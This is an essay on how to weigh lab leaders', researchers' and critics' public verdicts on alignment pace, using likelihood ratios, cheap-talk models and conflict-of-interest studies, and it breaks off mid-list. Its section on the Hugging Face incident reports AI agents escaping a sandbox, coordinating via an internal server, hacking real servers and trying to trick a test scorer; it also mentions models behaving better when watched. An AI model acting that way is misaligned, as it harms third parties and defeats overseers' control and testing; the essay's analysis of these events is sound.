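# How much weight public verdicts on the pace of AI alignment deserve

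## What are the public verdicts, and why does it matter who gives them?

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Most of the difficulty lies in that last case. A programmer can read twenty lines of code from an AI model and see whether they work, but nobody can do the same for months of research by a system that knows the subject better than its supervisors do. A system that has only learned to look obedient may also pass the same inspections as one that is obedient.

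Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ many of the people who work on alignment. A verdict on pace is a public judgment about whether alignment research is advancing fast enough relative to AI capabilities.

The verdicts conflict. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Nine months later, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both men knew the technology from the inside and left jobs over nearly opposite conclusions. Readers who cannot inspect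 the models have to decide what to make of the disagreement.

### Why outsiders rely on testimony

The capabilities half of the comparison is measured on numerical scales, though people dispute the figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited chart of the length of the tasks that models can complete. In November 2026 an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

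Alignment has no accepted equivalent. Developers do run tests, and the results are often encouraging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that more capable models also do better on several measures of alignment, including how closely they follow their developer's written rules for their behaviour. But it concludes that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that more capable models bring. That conclusion depends on a judgment about how much alignment is enough, which test scores can't provide. The essay calls its graphs "fake" because they show the author's intuitions.

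Better tests would only partly help. Coxon said models that recognise when someone is testing them are a routine part of his work, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. If a model behaves better under observation, its score overstates how well it will behave elsewhere, and nobody knows by how much. The systems people worry about most also do not exist yet. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since today's models are not really superhuman. Good results on these models therefore don't show whether alignment will succeed later on.

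The other reason for relying on testimony is that much of the evidence is held inside the companies. Many of the judgments are internal too. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its models, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for an internal audience. He published an adapted version about a month later, after comments from a long list of people, many of them colleagues. Outsiders might never have seen the argument, since nothing obliges a company to release such a document.

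### The Hugging Face incident

Many verdicts from the second half of 2026 cite the same event. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that carry out a long task without a person directing each step, and left off some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to use an internal server for software packages as a message board, reached the internet through the same server, and looked for ways to pass tests that they could not pass honestly. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging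 Face breach* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In their written reasoning, the agents most often gave the reason that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The aftermath shows how little an outsider can see. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement a day later. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the full report. They took no payment and read about 1,300 agent transcripts. But Greenblatt says the agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether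 the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. This access was unusually generous for the industry, but it still did not allow the investigators to answer the questions that matter most for a verdict on pace.

People who work at a frontier lab may not have a full view either. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of what the team had seen. An employee who sincerely said in June that OpenAI had its agents under control would have been wrong.

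Accounts also become less accurate as they are repeated. Outlook India described the event as the misbehaviour of one agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", but Hugging Face was the victim. Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported, and METR had by then documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across the major companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them or at least review the work, according to The Decoder. Until companies do so, the number of known incidents will depend as much on who looked for them and who disclosed them as on how well the models are aligned.

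### Three questions inside one verdict

People who say that alignment is or is not "on track" may be answering any of three questions:

- **Solvability:** can researchers find methods that align AI systems, including systems more capable than people?
- **Pace:** are they finding those methods fast enough, given how quickly capabilities grow?
- **Application:** will companies use the methods they have, even when doing so costs them time or money?

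A listener who mixes these up could take two statements from Anthropic for a split between an optimist and a pessimist. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the alignment problem "increasingly looks solvable". In September, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

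Leike and Amodei can both be right, because Leike was writing about solvability and Amodei about pace. A problem that takes five years to solve is solvable, but the solution is late if the systems that need it arrive in two. Amodei holds both views. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he believes building AI safely is possible and, in the next sentence, asked for a slowdown. Some of the difference in tone may come from the eight months between the January and September statements, during which the Hugging Face incident took place.

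Application is also separate from the other two. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but would not come without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors. Someone who heard only the first half of that statement would take him for an optimist. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also attaches conditions to his estimate. Transformer reports that he puts the existential risk from misalignment at 7 per cent if governments find the will to coordinate and developers invest heavily in safety, and that he calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

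The probabilities of disaster that speakers give generally have this problem. Hubinger puts the risk of human extinction over the next decade above 10 per cent, and Amodei has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly"; both figures appear in Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. Each figure combines judgements about whether alignment can be solved, how fast the work is going, whether its results will be applied and how competitors will behave. It may also include the risk that people misuse an obedient AI system, which is not a failure of alignment in the sense used here. Two speakers could therefore give the same figure and disagree about every part of it.

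Which systems a speaker has in mind also matters. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but the problem as a whole hard and unsolved. These views are consistent because he thinks the hard part is overseeing systems smarter than the people who oversee them. A headline writer could still take either a reassuring or an alarming quotation from the same essay.

The July incident is a good test of these distinctions because speakers cite it for different purposes. Amodei makes an argument about pace, giving the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down and arguing that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. Mother Jones, in *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again* (2026), treats it as the most prominent recent sign that no one knows how to keep AI reliably in line with human goals, which is closer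 to a claim about the state of the science. OpenAI's own account supports at least as well a third reading, that these were failures of application, because the company ran powerful agents with reduced safeguards and did not act on an early warning. The incident is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable, since it shows that one company's training and safeguards failed but not whether better ones could have worked.

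Sorting verdicts by question removes only some of the conflict. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction to between 5 and 8 per cent, assuming alignment makes no further progress. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than any frontier lab has existed. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence". Both men are judging roughly today's methods, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

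### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain or lose

Who gives a verdict matters because listeners mostly can't check the evidence themselves. This makes the speaker's stake relevant, meaning the money, standing or cause that gains or loses depending on what the audience believes. If a speaker would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, the audience learns very little from it.

A chief executive has an obvious stake in the company. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's offering followed in November, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. A lab's researchers depend on it for their pay, and their reputations are often tied to a particular approach to alignment.

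Coxon's incentives were more mixed than the headlines suggest. He told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have become his. That removes one financial motive. But Zvi writes that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, so he apparently still held some, perhaps from his earlier job at OpenAI. He also gained an audience when his announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint.

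MIRI sells no AI products and depends on donors. It campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Aaron Scher gave its current verdict in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that the field is trying to build such systems and "we don't know how to do that safely". The organisation has been pessimistic since at least April 2022, when its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy, that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. He published it on April Fools' Day, which left some readers unsure how literally to take it, but he set out much the same outlook at length that June.

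| Kind of speaker | Verdict | Date | Question it answers | Main stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Amodei, Anthropic: slow capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up | September 2026 | Pace | Runs a company that was preparing a share offering |
| Lab researcher | Leike, Anthropic: not solved, but looks solvable | January 2026 | Solvability | Employer's success; standing of his own line of research |
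| Person who resigned | Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic: neither company is acting responsibly | September 2026 | Application | Public reputation; gave up unvested Anthropic shares |
| MIRI | Scher: the field does not know how to build superintelligence safely | November 2026 | Pace | Donations; a campaign for a halt |
| Outside researcher | Russell, Berkeley: possible, but not without regulation | December 2025 | Solvability and application | Academic standing; long advocacy of regulation |
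| MIRI (historical) | Yudkowsky: humanity will not solve alignment | April 2022 | Pace | Donations; a reputation built on the problem |

Everyone in the table has something at stake, so ignoring interested parties would mean ignoring all of them. Nor can readers tell from a speaker's stake whether the verdict will be alarmed or reassuring. Amodei asked for a slowdown with a share offering ahead, when one might have expected him to reassure investors.

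One person also doesn't speak for a whole category. Hubinger and Leike both work at Anthropic, so they have the same employer to protect. But when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

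## How far should a statement by an interested speaker move a listener?

Hubinger's agreement with a critic of his employer seems to deserve more attention than a routine reassurance from the company would, and probability theory provides a way to quantify the difference.

Suppose a lab leader announces that alignment research is on track. How much this should change a listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the announcement is if alignment is on track than if it is not. If the leader would be equally likely to say it in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener has learned nothing about whether alignment is on track. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the listener's view should change.

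Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is on track and a 70 per cent chance that it is behind. The leader likes to reassure people, and would say "on track" 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 70 per cent of the time if it is false. Out of 100 such situations, alignment is on track in 30, and the leader says so in 27 of them. It is behind in the other 70, and the leader still says "on track" in 49. The listener therefore hears the reassurance 76 times, and it is true 27 times, or about 36 per cent, so the announcement raises the listener's confidence by only about six points.

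Now suppose the same leader says that alignment is falling behind. He would say this in 3 of the 30 good situations and 21 of the 70 bad ones, so he is right 21 times out of 24. The listener's belief in "behind" rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent. His bad news is informative because he habitually reassures people, the same habit that made his good news nearly worthless.

That result assumes that sounding alarmed goes against his interests. If he can also profit from alarm, he might say "falling behind" with probability 0.25 when alignment is on track and 0.3 when it is behind. Hearing him say it would then raise the listener's probability that alignment is behind to only about 74 per cent. His reassurances would also lose most of their remaining value as evidence.

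| Leader's incentives | Leader says | Probability if on track | Probability if behind | Belief in "behind" (was 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm is costly | "On track" | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 64% |
| Alarm is costly | "Falling behind" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 87.5% |
| Alarm can pay | "On track" | 0.75 | 0.7 | about 69% |
| Alarm can pay | "Falling behind" | 0.25 | 0.3 | about 74% |

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. Two listeners could agree on every technical question, hear Amodei call for a slowdown, and still end up at 74 and 87.5 per cent because they disagree about whether sounding the alarm benefits him.

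Ignorance weakens a statement as evidence just as bias does. An OpenAI employee who had not heard of the early warning signs would have vouched in June for the company's agents whether or not they were under control, so even his honest assurance would not have helped a listener much.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and statements against interest

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without penalty, whether it is true or false. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will, in effect, report only which part of a range the truth lies in.

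A small example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose progress on alignment has a true score between 0 and 100. Only the leader knows it, and listeners consider every score equally likely. The leader wants them to believe a score exactly 10 points above the truth. If listeners took his figures at face value, he would add 10. They would learn to subtract 10, he would start adding 20, and eventually they would learn nothing from his figures.

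Two words can still carry information if "poor" means any score below 30 and "good" means any score above it. Listeners who hear "poor" guess the middle of that range, 15, and those who hear "good" guess 65. A leader whose true score is 20 wants them to believe 30. He says "poor" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. A leader at 35 says "good", which is generous, and listeners who understand his incentives allow for that. If he wanted to add only 2 points instead of 10, a scale of five grades could still carry information. If he wanted to add 25 or more, no words would.

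According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, speakers who share their listeners' interests can reveal everything they know, while speakers whose interests are directly opposed can convey no information. Most people who give verdicts on alignment fall somewhere between, because they want the technology to go well but also want an audience, a budget or a rising share price. On this model, a listener should treat exact figures from such speakers as rough categories. The public can infer from Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" that he considers the risk substantial, but can learn little more from the exact figure.

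The example assumes that the leader wants to exaggerate only by a limited amount. If he wanted the public to be as optimistic as possible whatever the truth, he would say "good" every time.

Speakers also usually risk something by lying in public. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to communication in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A company's blog post is close to cheap talk. A prospectus for a share offering is further along the continuum because investors can sue over false statements in it.

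A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what it conveys. Any dealer can put a "reliable" sticker on a used car, but a three-year guarantee will ruin a dealer who sells bad cars. The cost has to depend on whether the claim is true, or at least on whether the speaker believes it. The buyer learns less from an expensive advertising campaign, because it costs the dealer the same whether the car is good or bad.

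OpenAI gave some evidence of its sincerity when it let METR and Redwood investigators read its agents' transcripts, because a company with worse things in its records would have risked more by opening them. The access was weak evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the agreement put that question out of scope. Employees who resign and give up shares to speak also give listeners reason to think they are sincere, though sincere speakers can still be wrong.

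A statement against interest harms the speaker's position, so self-interest is a poor explanation for it. A leader makes such a statement when he admits that alignment is falling behind even though alarm hurts him. But listeners can misjudge a speaker's interests. If they think alarm hurts the leader when it actually helps him, they will treat his admission as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 when the ratio is really 1.2.

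### When several speakers count as one

A reader who finds five alarmed researchers will naturally be more worried than a reader who finds one. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when this is a mistake. Suppose X says that alignment is behind, and then Y says so too. Y's agreement adds a likelihood ratio of its own:

P(Y agrees, given that X said it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X said it and it is false)

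If Y is a devoted follower who repeats whatever X says, Y is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1, and the listener learns nothing from Y. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time but is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Whether speakers reached their views independently can make a large difference. Suppose three leaders like the one in the first example, who have something to lose by raising alarm, all say alignment is falling behind. If they reached this view independently, each contributes a ratio of 3, and the listener's belief that alignment is behind rises from 70 to about 98 per cent. If two of them are reflecting the third's view, it rises only to 87.5 per cent. If the second and third are partly independent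 and contribute 1.5 each, it rises to about 94 per cent.

People who work on alignment often share training, an employer or a circle of friends, any of which can lead them to the same conclusion whether or not it is true. Goldman thinks such dependence is normal among experts. Even when two specialists never influence each other directly, they have often learned from the same third person.

Agreement between experts can still carry weight when they have been in contact. Goldman describes two ways for a second speaker to add something. The second speaker can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as two scientists do when they run different experiments, or can hear the first speaker's reasons, look hard for objections the first speaker missed, and accept the conclusion only after answering them. Agreement from the colleagues who commented on Hubinger's essay counts for something if they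 tried to refute it and failed, but for very little if they just read it and agreed. An outsider can't tell from the acknowledgements which of these happened.

Shared evidence causes a similar problem. If ten people cite the Hugging Face incident, they have given ten interpretations of one event, and a listener who treats these as ten separate pieces of evidence counts that event ten times.

A small group can outweigh a large one if its members formed their views more independently. Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. Similarly, an open letter with hundreds of signatures may deserve less weight than the judgments of three people who each studied the question separately.

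### What later checks found in finance and medicine

Interested speakers could mislead people in all these ways. Researchers in other fields have measured how far they actually do.

The clearest case comes from the stock market. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a large fee. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Analysts who bring in underwriting business can earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who don't. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

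Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), collected the "buy" recommendations that analysts made on a sample of 391 American companies in their first year after going public in 1990 or 1991. Of the 214 recommendations, 112 came from analysts at the lead underwriter and 102 from analysts elsewhere. Over the next year, the underwriters' picks did 5.3 per cent worse than shares in companies of similar size, while the other analysts' picks did 13.1 per cent better.

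Of the 14 main underwriting banks, 12 did better when they recommended companies they had not underwritten, which is evidence against the explanation that these banks employed worse analysts. One might have expected underwriters to do better with their own clients, since they investigate a company closely before they sell its shares and their analysts could know more. The timing of the recommendations is also suggestive, because shares had typically fallen in the month before an underwriter recommended them and risen in the month before anyone else did.

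Investors seem to have partly allowed for the underwriters' interest. Prices rose by 2.7 per cent around an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4 per cent around one from another analyst, though this difference is only marginally significant. Even if the difference is real, the discount was far too small, given the 18-point gap that opened up over the following year.

Even so, 41 per cent of the underwriters' picks beat their comparison group, against 51 per cent of the other picks. An investor who ignored all the underwriters' recommendations would have missed many good shares. A conflict of interest can therefore cause a large bias on average and still be a fairly weak clue to whether any single statement is right.

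*Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicted analysts' research was a credible way to signal good inside news that securities law made too risky to state openly, and that markets benefited. Michaely and Womack's returns are hard to reconcile with this, at least for the two years they studied, because shares of companies with good inside news should have done well.

It is less clear whether the analysts knew they were misleading anyone. A company tends to choose the bank that values it most highly, so the winning bank's analysts may sincerely overrate it. Michaely and Womack could not use price data to distinguish this selection effect from deliberate bias, so they described their findings to 31 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. Those ten spoke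 against their own interest, which is a reason to take them seriously, but the sample is tiny, and Michaely and Womack concede that press stories may have influenced the answers.

Self-selection, an innocent explanation for employees' optimism, may matter more at frontier labs than it did at banks. Someone who thinks a lab's approach to alignment is hopeless is less likely to apply for a job there, so the optimism can be entirely sincere and still partly reflect who chose to work at the company.

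The evidence from medicine covers far more studies but is a weaker test of who was right. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, which pools the results of medical research, reviewed 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It found that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 and 67 of every 100 company-funded studies would be, respectively. The gap can be much wider in particular fields. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

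The Cochrane reviewers also looked for the usual signs of poor method, such as patients dropping out or researchers reporting only some outcomes. They found no difference between the two groups, except that company-funded studies did better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who receives which treatment. They concluded that the standard checks miss the bias. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), which includes an interview with the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, mentions the framing of questions and the design of studies as ways sponsors can influence the outcome. For instance, a company could run a flawless trial of its drug against a rival drug it expects to beat.

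These comparisons have no independent measure, such as a share price, to show which group was nearer the truth. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works. The reviewers rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. But they found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies, and a preference for promising drugs would not explain that difference.

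Even if a lab runs its own safety tests well, that seems to be weak evidence that it chose to measure the right thing. The tables in its report probably deserve more trust than the summary.

### Why disclosure is not enough

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether listeners can correct for bias when speakers declare their interests. People estimated the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. According to Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses were told of the conflict.

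Disclosing the conflict made things worse. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning and expected the estimator to discount their advice. Estimators did discount it, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so those who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who did not.

The coin-jar experiment is very different from a public argument about AI, and later experiments have not all agreed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most real bias is less visible, even to the person who has it. Reputation may help more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers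 had reputations to protect. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Speakers on alignment build reputations slowly because nobody can directly check whether their claims are right. So when a researcher adds "I hold shares in the company" to a reassuring post, readers should still discount the post, probably by more than feels polite.

### Goldman's five tests

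Discounting tells a listener how much to trust one speaker. It does not say what to do when two experts contradict each other, as Dalrymple and Soares do. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in such a case:

1. the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including any formal credentials;
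4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

A novice can seldom follow the technical parts of experts' arguments but, as Goldman points out, can still notice who answers whom. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, even if the novice cannot judge whether the rebuttals are right. Speed and polish are poor clues, because coaching can produce both. Long written exchanges are of some use for this test, but short quotations in the press are not.

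Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when some of them are repeating others' views. Credentials also help only a little. A degree or a job at a frontier lab shows that someone understands how AI models work, but no institution certifies people in judging whether alignment will keep up with capabilities.

Evidence about a speaker's interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman considers it legitimate whenever one expert is clearly more compromised than the other, but observes that both are often compromised, as is usual with alignment. He worries more about biases that run through a whole field, because novices have trouble seeing them. Researchers who depend on grants may get used to overstating their findings to outsiders. In alignment, that habit could inflate claims of danger as easily as claims of progress.

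Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, since a novice can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but everyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. This test only works for speakers who have made checkable predictions.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and some philosophers are less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little chance of settling an expert dispute by themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better justified belief. This doubt may be right for some disagreements about alignment. A listener who finds no real difference between two experts on any of the five tests should stay close to their original view.

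### Is it a fallacy to judge motives?

Some readers will object that this approach commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. If Amodei is right that capabilities are advancing faster than safety, he is right whether or not his company is about to sell shares.

The objection holds against anyone who infers that a claim is false just because the speaker profits from making it. A speaker's motive can only bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, the value at which a listener's belief stays the same, so it gives the listener no reason to believe the opposite. In the first example, even the leader who liked to reassure people moved the listener slightly toward his view.

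A speaker's motives matter because listeners rely on the speaker in place of evidence they cannot examine. Once they can examine it, the speaker matters less. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with two scenarios in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In the first, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. In the second, two people make surprising claims about physics. One explains his reasoning in detail with references, while the other makes several leaps of faith. Here the listener has arguments to judge, and the better he can judge them, the less he needs to know about who is speaking.

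A speaker's motive matters more the more a listener has to take the statement on trust. A valid mathematical proof is just as valid when a liar presents it. An experiment with published code and data comes close, because other people can run it again. A claim based on tests that only the company has seen depends heavily on trust, and so does a researcher's sense, after years in the field, that the problem is starting to look solvable.

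Listeners who have checked an argument still have to consider the speaker's motive and ask what the speaker would have preferred not to show them. An interested speaker can say only true things and leave out the rest. Every step of a reassuring report may hold up while three worse results go unpublished.

Verdicts on pace usually mix claims that a listener can check with claims that they can't. A patient reader of the "fake graphs" essay can look up the test scores behind it. Whether the improvement is large enough is the author's judgment, and the author's interests bear fully on that. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has interests too. They don't bear on his argument about Arthur, which readers can check, but they do bear on his statement that humanity will not solve alignment.

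## Do commercial pressures push lab leaders towards reassurance or alarm?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), whereas a fall would be expected if safety warnings cost chief executives money.

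One day of trading doesn't prove that raising the alarm is profitable, because AI shares had been volatile for weeks and investors may have had other reasons to buy. But the rise casts doubt on the assumption that Amodei has something to lose by raising the alarm, and that assumption made the difference between 87.5 and 74 per cent in the worked example above. Whether he does depends on what investors, customers, recruits, regulators and courts reward.

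### Investors

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*. Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The offering is over, but each founder still has almost as much at stake in the share price as before. At $78 a share, $18 billion is about 230 million shares, and the rise in the share price on 30 November made that many shares worth over $3 billion more.

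Investors usually want to hear that a product is safe and that its maker will not slow down. Yet Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, and the shares still sold for more than expected. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because the company's lawyers would want it there to reduce the risk of lawsuits, whether or not anyone was worried.

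OpenAI is still private but has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as a reason for waiting, calling this an "ill-advised moment" and pointing to the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

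Giving up a share offering for safety would be a costly signal of concern, but OpenAI had other reasons to wait. According to Business Today's *2026 public debut*, the New York Times had reported in June that the company was considering a delay until 2027, amid volatile markets. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, its finance chief told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility. Altman would probably have announced much the same timetable even if he had not been worried about safety.

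### Customers and recruits

At the end of September, 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. A business that lets an AI agent work on its software wants to know the agent will follow instructions, so customers reward a lab for reassuring them about the product it is selling.

Alarm about future models can still work as advertising, since a system powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds capable of ordinary office work. This only works for claims about capability. Few customers would pay more for a product because its maker admitted that it sometimes ignores instructions. Amodei makes both kinds of claim in his September essay, where he acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents than the Hugging Face attack had happened at Anthropic too. Marketing is a poor explanation for that admission, although Anthropic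 had already disclosed the incidents in July.

Recruitment gives leaders a clearer reason to sound worried. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. By his account, then, a reputation for taking risks seriously helps Anthropic hire. The newsletter writer Zvi approves of this but worries that candidates may name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job.

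Job candidates also need some hope, and a company whose leader said alignment was impossible would struggle to hire anyone to work on it. Anthropic had a particular reason to think about this audience in November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally.

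### Regulators and courts

Technology executives have traditionally feared that alarm would bring regulation. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. The incentive is different for a leader who expects regulation anyway, because a company that asks for rules early has more influence over what they contain.

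The risk of being sued mostly gives lab leaders a reason to stay silent about danger. If a chief executive says publicly that his company's systems could escape control and one of them later does, the people it harms can quote him to show that he knew of the danger. Amodei has taken that risk. He also argues in Part 2 of his essay, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. That goes against Anthropic's interest, but less than it may seem, because he wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, which he presents as a continuation of existing law. A rule that made them pay for all the harm their systems cause would cost them far more.

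Commercial pressures favour a combination of alarm and reassurance, in which AI is extremely powerful and dangerous but a careful company can make it safe. Amodei's stated view is close to this. Zvi argues that Amodei has to believe AI can be made safe, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, so he could hardly announce that he had lost hope and go on running the company.

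His warning that capabilities are outrunning safety helps him with some audiences and hurts him with others, so it should shift a listener's view by an amount between the two figures in the worked example. In nearly any circumstances, he would have to say he believes AI can be built safely, so that statement should hardly shift the listener's view at all.

### What Amodei's essays ask for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that extra time has only recently become useful. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from watching them. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability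 could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. The uses he has in mind include interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He proposes three steps:

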